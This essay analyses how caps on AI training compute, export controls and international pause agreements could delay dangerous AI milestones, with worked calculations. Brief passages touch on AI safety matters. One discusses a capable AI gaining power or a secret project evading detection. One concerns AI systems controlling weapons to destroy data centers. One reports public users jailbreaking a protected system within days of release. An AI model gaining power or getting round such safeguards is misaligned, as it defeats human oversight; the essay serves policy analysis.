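Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause in AI development could last ten years or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. They argue that going well beyond current models takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheater would have to convince the world that all of those chips were doing something else.

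The running example shows roughly how much the condition matters. Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. If 0.1% of about 50 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden and one developer controlled them all, it would have 50,000. In nine months at 30% utilization, they could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the example's cap. The developer would reach the milestone after 6.3 years at g = 3.5 and after 3.5 years at g = 10. Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 2.2-fold a year for the pause to last ten years.

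This is close to a worst case for the hidden stock, and the pause would probably also lower g by restricting experiments, although the proposal would keep some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for declared, open research. A decade therefore seems possible, but it depends on whether AI systems can keep improving algorithms without many experiments, which is unresolved. The inference chips could run very large numbers of AI systems doing this research, unless the approved models refused such work or inspectors watched for it.

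The English version of the essay, in Mint, raises other difficulties. Countries might abandon the pause if the census of existing chips isn't thorough enough, and governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. Companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competitor, so regulators would have to keep them from exploiting their position. The pause may be weakest during the transition. William Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development, though he thinks chips leave a long trail of sales and tax records that would help inspectors find them.

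### Economic use and misuse under a training cap

If governments stopped training tomorrow, people could still use today's models. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that these models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Growth in inference compute supports this argument, since businesses could run many more copies of the models, and a few well-funded users could pay for unusually long reasoning on hard problems. A forecast that equates a training cap with a halt to AI's economic effects would be badly wrong. A rule like the AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute for outside customers would direct more of the freed compute to these uses and less to a developer's own research.

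A training cap also leaves inference available for harmful uses. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a new model, and can concentrate inference on the few tasks that matter. Barnett would leave inference unrestricted only while existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips run only approved models, even at small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that software that screens prompts and outputs for forbidden research gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every cluster, because inference takes relatively few chips.

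Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that fifteen build on technology that major providers already use. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and users who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper not to train a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. A cap that takes effect before such a model exists may need no rule on inference. A later cap can keep larger training runs from increasing the danger, but it can't reduce what people can already do with the existing model.

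## Allowing for countries and companies outside the limit

The running example caps every training run in the world, which no government can do alone. When a limit covers only some developers, the first model to reach a milestone may come from a developer outside it:

date of the milestone = the earlier of (best developer under the cap, best developer outside it)

An analyst therefore has to repeat the estimate for the strongest outsider, using that outsider's compute and rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the outsider's largest run at date 0 is 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the leader's, and its algorithms are equally good. If its runs grow fourfold and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold each year, it reaches the milestone after ln(10,000) ÷ ln(14) = 3.5 years. The leader would have taken 2.6 years without the cap and needs 5.5 with it. The cap therefore delays the milestone by about ten months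 instead of almost three years, and the outsider takes the lead after 20 months.

| Growth of the outsider's runs a year | Its algorithmic progress a year | Years until it passes the capped leader | Years until it reaches the milestone | Delay of the first model at the milestone, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

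In the second row, the outsider's algorithms improve at half the logarithmic rate, as they might if the leader kept its methods secret. In the third, the outsider is also short of chips, so the capped leader reaches the milestone first and the cap has its full effect. Keeping chips and methods from outsiders can therefore matter as much as the cap. The United States has tried to keep chips from China since 2022 but has not capped its own developers.

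### American chip controls up to late 2026

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to ship H100s and similar chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the licensing requirements as having expanded gradually since then, "in fits and starts", to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models.

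China has much less compute than the United States. It had about 15% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest a somewhat smaller share. If smugglers brought in around 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and these were a third of China's total, China had about 2 million, or a tenth of AI chips sold worldwide. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

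The controls loosened for a while in 2026. In January the government began to consider license applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. By May 11 the government had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. Delivering all of them would have raised China's stock by more than 40%.

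Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that very few had reached China. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200 to make China less dependent on American technology. Counting licenses would therefore greatly overstate how much the policy had loosened.

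A rule on rented chips that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule should keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. As in the MIRI draft's site limit, total processing performance is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations a second) multiplied by the bits per operation, so an H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. In nine months at 30% utilization, 750 H100s could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3 but only about half a percent of the running example's cap.

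Data centers that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Most of the rule's effect on Chinese developers is therefore still to come.

### The Diffusion Rule as a cap on each country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited chip exports by country. The United States and 18 close allies had no quota, and the existing restrictions on China stayed in place. Most other countries could each import 790 million units of processing performance between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota. Companies that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s, and small orders didn't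 count toward the quotas.

In nine months, 50,000 H100s can perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 70% of what Grok 4 took. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year from GPT-6 Astra's roughly 10^27 FLOP, they will be near 6 × 10^27 by the end of 2027, or about 16 times what a country at its quota could have managed. With equally good algorithms, that is a lag of about a year:

ln(16) ÷ ln(14) = 1.05 years

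The same chips could have run about 165,000 copies of the 300-billion-parameter model from the inference example, so the quotas would have restricted training much more than everyday use. Better algorithms would have loosened the quotas, but faster chips wouldn't have, because the quotas counted computing rate and not the number of chips.

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the worldwide licensing requirement was replaced by narrower controls, including licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

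The rule therefore offers no evidence on whether quotas would have constrained anyone. It suggests that a forecast for a similar cap should include a fair chance that the government drops it before it binds.

### How far China trails

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best recent figure. It takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew every day after that because no better open model appeared. A single reading can therefore be off by a month or more, depending on who released a model last.

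The gap also depends on the test used to measure it. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, though the average gap on Epoch AI's general index had been four months in May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to what the models can do.

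These all compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because companies in both countries make both kinds. But Moonshot and its Chinese rivals have recently made most of the strongest open models, so three to ten months is a reasonable range for China as well.

A developer can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, a developer three months behind has about half as much as the leader. If progress doubles in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a developer three months behind has about a quarter as much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, says the months are "denser now".

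### Why China's lag is weak evidence about a universal cap

The lag doesn't measure what a cap would do, because the export controls never held China's compute at a fixed level. Chinese developers used chips that were smuggled, licensed, rented abroad or made domestically, and their total compute kept growing.

Chinese developers also learned from models trained on chips they couldn't buy. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that this explains the performance of Kimi K3, an earlier model, and credits changes to its architecture. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped but was far from the full explanation.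 Chinese developers can also use algorithms that American labs found by running experiments on far more compute. Under a universal cap, no developer could learn from a leader with unlimited compute, so progress could slow much more than it has in China.

Other differences suggest that China's lag overstates the effect of a universal cap. Some Chinese developers would probably trail even with all the chips they wanted. Amazon is an American company and isn't short of chips, yet its open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls also reduce a country's whole stock of chips, which slows experiments as well as training, while a cap on training runs doesn't restrict experiments. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to tell whether the lag overstates or understates the cap's effect overall.

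The November rule may provide better evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do. If their models fall further behind in 2027 than those of a company like DeepSeek, which has adapted to Huawei's chips, much of the difference would probably be due to compute. New safeguards against distillation took effect around the same time, but they apply to all the companies, so comparing the companies with each other would partly cancel out the safeguards' effect.

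### Whether the controls work or backfire

Chinese developers' release plans are the most direct sign that the controls work. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the company's usual six months between major releases to twelve or more, because data centers in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the new computing rule could push the release into 2027.

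China's domestic chips are far from closing the gap. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 4 bits, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 to 50 × 10^15, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. China would need roughly 20 of the Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, not counting the power and networking the extra chips require. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

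The argument that the controls backfire is mostly about their later effects. A company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei customers and experience it would otherwise lack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If so, the United States would lose leverage it might want later. Inspectors under an international cap would also have to monitor a second chip supply chain, which could be less open to them than the one through Taiwan and the Netherlands.

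Scarce compute may also push developers toward methods that need less of it. Z.AI says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. When Chinese companies release such models openly, everyone can study and copy the methods. In the running example, the controls would then lower C for China while raising g for everybody. But labs with plenty of chips also look for efficient methods, and nobody knows how many of these methods would have appeared without the controls.

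Both cases could be right about different years. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, and the November rule may well delay them more in 2027. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year because it will show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Forecasters who assume that today's dependence on Nvidia will last into the 2030s seem much too confident.

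### Why a halt would buy more time than the lag

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put China four to eight months behind in raw capability, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If a follower kept moving at the same speed, it would reach the leader's frozen position in exactly the time by which it trailed. The longer estimate assumes that China would slow down, since much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States:

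catch-up time = lag × (speed while following ÷ speed alone)

If China is six months behind and would take twelve months to catch up, then on its own it would advance at half its present speed. At the ends of the project's range, the figure would be a third or two-thirds.

The slowdown would probably be gradual. American companies could keep selling access to their existing models during a halt, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them if the safeguards allowed it. But distillation helps less as a developer's own model approaches the capability of the one it is distilling, and it doesn't help the developer go beyond that level. China might therefore close the first few months of the gap quickly, take longer to close the rest, and find it harder still to pull ahead.

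The one-year estimate could be too low or too high. It was made before the rule on overseas computing, and if losing that compute really doubled the time between Moonshot's releases, catching up could take well over a year. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true frontier is further away than it appears from released models. Catching up could take less time if the Chinese government saw a chance to take the lead and pooled its companies' chips into one project, or stole American models or methods. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state.

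### Domestic and international limits

The catch-up time roughly determines how long an American limit could slow the country's companies before they lost the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year in total, and the United States could speed up again if China got close. Lifland's modeling suggests that a 90-day wait would delay the American frontier by five months, which might use up nearly half of that year. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades, because it would slow the followers too.

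The first row of the earlier table shows a similar contrast. Adding one outsider that starts with a tenth of the compute cuts the cap's delay from 2.9 years to 0.9. That outsider is hypothetical, so the result is close to the project's year only by coincidence. But in both cases, a domestic limit gains only as much time as the best outsider takes to catch up.

A limit on American companies would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States might have a larger lead at dangerous levels of capability if companies used the time to improve their security. If they race with their present security, China might just steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds it. This argument depends on companies improving their security much faster than they otherwise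 would, and a limit on compute doesn't make them do that.

International limits take longer to arrange because at least one more government has to agree to the rules and the inspectors. The project thinks that unprepared governments might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while to convince the other that they had stopped. With preparation, they could leave the chips running and check what the chips were being used for. A domestic limit might help bring about an international one, since China might adopt one too and the United States would have gained experience in enforcing such rules. But China could instead take the lead in AI, and no past case shows which is more likely.

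### Limits that companies set for themselves

A company that slows down has much less time than a country before its rivals catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that on one prominent index Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its most expensive setting but ties with rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the next setting down. If one of two tied companies stops and the other continues at the same speed, progress at the frontier is hardly delayed. The only delay comes from the second company losing whatever it had been learning from the first.

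Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1, the day after Anthropic announced its training delay. Developers plan such releases long in advance, so these weren't responses to Anthropic, but they show how little of the industry one company's promise covers.

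Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has kept its promise. They can see when a model comes out, but a late release has many possible causes. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is late too, though Z.AI never announced a pause. To confirm a pause, an auditor would need to see how the company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access, from written answers to questions up to auditors who work inside the company with the same access as privileged employees. An auditor with only the lower levels of access has to trust much of what the company says. Even full access to one company doesn't show what its competitors are doing, and each company will slow down only if it believes the others have.

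Companies could try to agree on a common limit, such as the one on perplexity that Pachocki proposed. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman linking that idea to safety standards that several companies had already promised the White House they would develop. The AI Futures Project compares such an agreement to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in a single round but both do better by cooperating over many. Companies could slow down in small steps while watching one another. The project warns that this is very fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing.

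Antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors may break it by agreeing to hold back a product. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against explicit coordination. Until a government approves or requires a common limit, it seems safer to model each company's pause separately.

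### Undeclared computing

Even a limit that every government signs will miss some chips, because detection is imperfect. An analyst can model this by assuming that one developer holds an undeclared share s of the world's stock, as in the hardwired-pause example, where s was 0.1%. With the same 50 million H100-equivalents and nine-month run, the largest hidden run is about s × 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP. That run equals the running example's cap when s is about 0.3%. If s is smaller, compliant developers reach the milestone first, so the hidden chips don't change the date.

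| Undeclared share in one project | Hidden run (FLOP) | Years until it reaches the milestone | Delay compared with no cap, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 3.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

In the top row, the capped developers arrive first, after 5.5 years, so the delay is the full 2.9 years. At g = 3.5, each tenfold increase in the hidden share brings the hidden project's date forward by 1.8 years. At g = 10, the same increase would bring it forward by only one year.

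Export controls give some idea of how large s can get. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China made up 1.5% to 8% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If one project held that many, it would defeat much of the cap's purpose. But those chips went to many buyers, and they weren't subject to the international registration and inspection after sale that the stricter treaty proposals would require. In the table, a share split evenly among ten projects counts as a tenth of its size. The table also assumes that the hidden project's algorithms are as good as anyone's, which is doubtful for a group that has to work in secret.

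Since nobody knows s, a forecast should weight several values by their probability. With a 70% chance that the largest hidden project has less than 0.3% of the stock and a 30% chance that it has 1%, the average delay is 0.7 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 2.6 years. The average doesn't show that in the worse case, the first developer to reach the milestone is one that no inspector is watching.

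## Planning for the end of the limit

The delays calculated so far assume that a cap stays in force until somebody reaches the milestone. Governments could end it sooner by lifting it, letting it expire or abandoning it in a dispute. What happens next depends mostly on how much computing power and knowledge have built up by then.

### The jump after three years

An overhang is existing compute that a rule stops developers from using for training, but that they could use at once if the rule ended. The cap in the running example limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP but doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. If the hardware available for a single run keeps growing fourfold a year, after three years it can support a run of 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 4³ = 64 times the cap. A developer could start that run on the day the cap ended.

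| Years after date 0 | Effective compute without a cap | Effective compute with a three-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| 3, just before the cap ends | 2.7 × 10^30 | 4.3 × 10^28 |
| 3, first run after the cap ends | 2.7 × 10^30 | 2.7 × 10^30 |

The jump only returns the developer to the path it would have followed without a cap. If the cap had slowed algorithmic progress to 1.9-fold a year, the first run after the cap ended would reach only 4.4 × 10^29. That run could exceed the no-cap path only if the cap had sped up research, for example because developers used the freed chips for more experiments.

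But the change would be much faster. Without a cap, effective compute takes 19 months to rise 64-fold. Once the cap ends, it rises that much in one training run, which might last 100 days. The time horizon would grow about 6.5-fold in that single step, based on the slope Whitfill and colleagues measured. Nobody would have tested or used any models in between.

The delay also depends on when the cap ends. A permanent cap delays the milestone by 2.9 years, but a cap that ends after three years delays it by about five months, because the first large run afterwards exceeds 10^30. A cap that ends after two years doesn't delay the milestone at all.

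A real jump would probably be smaller or slower. If hardware for the largest run grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips, 2.6-fold a year, the overhang after three years would be 18-fold. A run with 64 times the compute also needs eight times as much data under Chinchilla scaling. Engineers who had trained nothing above 10^27 FLOP for three years might need several attempts to make a much larger run work.

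Governments that end a cap deliberately can also raise it in steps. If they raised it fourfold a year from the third year on, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year, the same rate as without a cap, and the milestone would arrive after 4.2 years. But the 64-fold overhang would remain throughout, so this works only while governments can still enforce the cap.

### Whether chips would pile up

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that companies might not keep buying chips that they couldn't use for larger runs. AI developers are among the main customers for these chips, so a ban on AI progress should slow chip development too. The ban would also drive away investors, who might return quickly, and researchers, who probably wouldn't.

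That seems right for a ban on all progress, which is the case AI Impacts considered. It is less convincing for a cap on training runs. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and companies under such a cap could still earn money by running inference on every chip they bought.

AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. It searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth because an important input had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could get jet engines after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but speeds never quite got back to the old trend,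 and then progress paused again.

Optical fiber followed the expected curve more closely, but its pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered the US navy between the world wars as a partial example. But no other great power's navy followed the same pattern, and naval spending depends more on international tension than on technology.

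The post suggests that examples are lacking partly because governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. They have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the ban.

This is decent evidence that overhangs are rare, but much weaker evidence about what happens once one exists. Testing that requires a technology that was paused from outside while one of its inputs steadily improved, and AI Impacts describes very few. One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Scaling laws support the objection, because an AI developer with 64 times the compute can get a better model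 from much the same methods, whereas a racing team had to design a new car around the jet engine.

A government can prevent most of the overhang by also limiting chip production or by phasing out chips that can train models, but it would then give up much of the economic benefit of cheaper inference.

The time gained might justify even a full-size jump. In the running example, the uncapped developer passes an effective compute of 4.3 × 10^28 after 17 months, while the capped developer stays below it for three years. The cap therefore adds 19 months below that level and removes 19 months of gradual progress above it. This is worthwhile if researchers can learn what they need from the weaker models, but not if the important problems appear only in the stronger ones.

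### Breakout time

Breakout time is the interval between leaving an agreement and reaching a dangerous capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

For a developer that already has enough chips, the calculation is:

breakout time = R ÷ (A × FLOP per day)

Suppose the running example's milestone is the dangerous capability and a developer leaves after three years. A is then 43, so the developer needs 10^30 ÷ 43 = 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Its hardware can perform 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 6.4 × 10^26 a day, so the run takes 36 days. If inspectors visited once a month, the other governments might have less than a week to respond.

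If the governments had frozen the stock of chips at its date-0 level, the developer would need a run 23 times as large as its hardware could perform in 100 days. Even if its compute immediately resumed growing fourfold a year, it would have to wait about 14 months before it could train the model. Limiting chips therefore makes the breakout time about 12 times as long in this case.

Breakout time also shrinks while everyone obeys the rule, because algorithms improve and chips accumulate. A developer that left after one year would have to wait another 1.6 years before it could train the model, and one that left after two years would wait seven months. After five years, when the hardware has reached the physical ceiling and A is 525, the run would take about a day, so inspections that work well in the first year could be useless by then.

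The formula leaves out AI's contribution to research, which could shorten the interval further. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a company that is a year away from superintelligence when an agreement begins in 2029. By 2033, it might be only a month away, because it would have far more compute for the same research.

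### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed plan so far for a limit that might collapse. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the plan Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast, putting the chance of anything similar happening at 5% to 20%.

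Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centers. They would move nearly all of these chips to sites that both sides could audit. Companies would keep training models there under a capability ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend years using those AI systems for alignment research.

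The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. In the running example, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips reaches the milestone much sooner, after 4.2 years at g = 3.5. It would take ten years only if g were about 1.7. The milestones may differ, but the estimate clearly depends on a secret project improving its algorithms slowly.

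Plan A tries to ensure this by letting compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress. Developers would publish their research, and the participating countries would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Kokotajlo's main reason is that governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks that larger versions of familiar models are safer than new designs, and that plentiful compute would let developers use safety methods that make a model ten times as expensive to run.

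The drawback is a large overhang. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the agreement could also start using the banned methods immediately, because everyone would have read about them.

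Collapse of the agreement is one of the main scenarios for Plan A. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team put the chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at around 50%. The same person estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by 2040.

### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

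The plan would use mutually assured compute destruction to guard against the agreement's collapse. Each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the agreement began, which would return both to roughly the compute they had before it. New chips would need a regular code from the rival country to keep running. As a second safeguard, the United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of a world war.

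Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within days, and he is even less sure that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that deters a country from a nuclear attack would here deter it from punishing a cheater, since it would lose its own data centers in return. Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, so carrying out the threat might destroy most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries would keep their older chips, leaving China with a tenth of America's compute, down from about half.

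Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be, so that no government destroys data centers over a tariff dispute. If other governments let a violation pass, he argues, they probably judged it to be fairly safe, and the world would still have gained several years of slower progress. His argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Public logs of what each research data center was doing would help governments detect violations, but they wouldn't make a president more willing to do severe economic damage to enforce the limit.

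Davidson suggests that governments could program AI systems to destroy the data centers automatically. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI systems control over weapons during a crisis in which people might not trust them.

Whether a fast collapse makes the plan a mistake depends on how great the danger would have been without the plan. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times as fast adds little risk. But if the risk would otherwise have been 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself rapidly, the extra chips could make the risk much higher.

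### Limiting chips instead

Davidson leans toward the opposite approach, which is to stop building chip factories and data centers and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. A government that starts this way can add chips later, whereas one that starts by adding chips would have to destroy valuable property to change course. If the agreement failed, companies would also need time to build more hardware, as in the 14-month case above. The main disadvantage, Davidson concedes, is that adding compute is probably a safer way to raise capability, because very large models can do their reasoning in text that people can read. Better algorithms, unlike chips, are also likely to leak to secret projects.

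*Additional Research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits capability mainly through compute, and says it would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks such a version could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The running example gives 18 years if experimental compute stays fixed and research staff keep growing, so the range is plausible, but only if AI systems can't replace experiments.

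Governments could go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. Plan A raises the concern that this would make a small secret project more powerful. Under the plan, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would stay far behind the legal ones, and according to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks governments could adjust the pace of legal research to keep it there. If all legal development stopped, the same project could take the lead by continuing. In nine months, 100,000 H100s can perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 70% of the running example's cap.

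This worry seems reasonable over decades but less so over a few years. The hidden chips would wear out, and the project couldn't easily buy replacements and would have few outside researchers to learn from. Even a very capable AI would find it harder to gain power in a world with few computers and robots than in the heavily automated one that Plan A would create.

### Conditions for ending the limit

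Even with a plan for collapse, governments still have to decide when to end a limit that is working. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

A treaty with no end date can still end. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed for an unlimited period. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

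Finke assumes a cap on training compute that NATO members and China have signed, and looks for conditions under which they should raise it. A good condition has to be accurate, meaning that it holds only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. The signatories also have to be able to verify it. It should leave them enough sovereignty that they don't prefer to cheat, and it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

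| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition for ending | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| One joint project that develops AI for the world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
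| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Better preparedness, which includes research on AI safety and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or mass unemployment, gets the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers tried to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours, none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as sufficient, the cap would have been relaxed because of a defense that didn't hold.

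A fixed time limit is easy to verify but gives no information about risk. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, which would increase the overhang.

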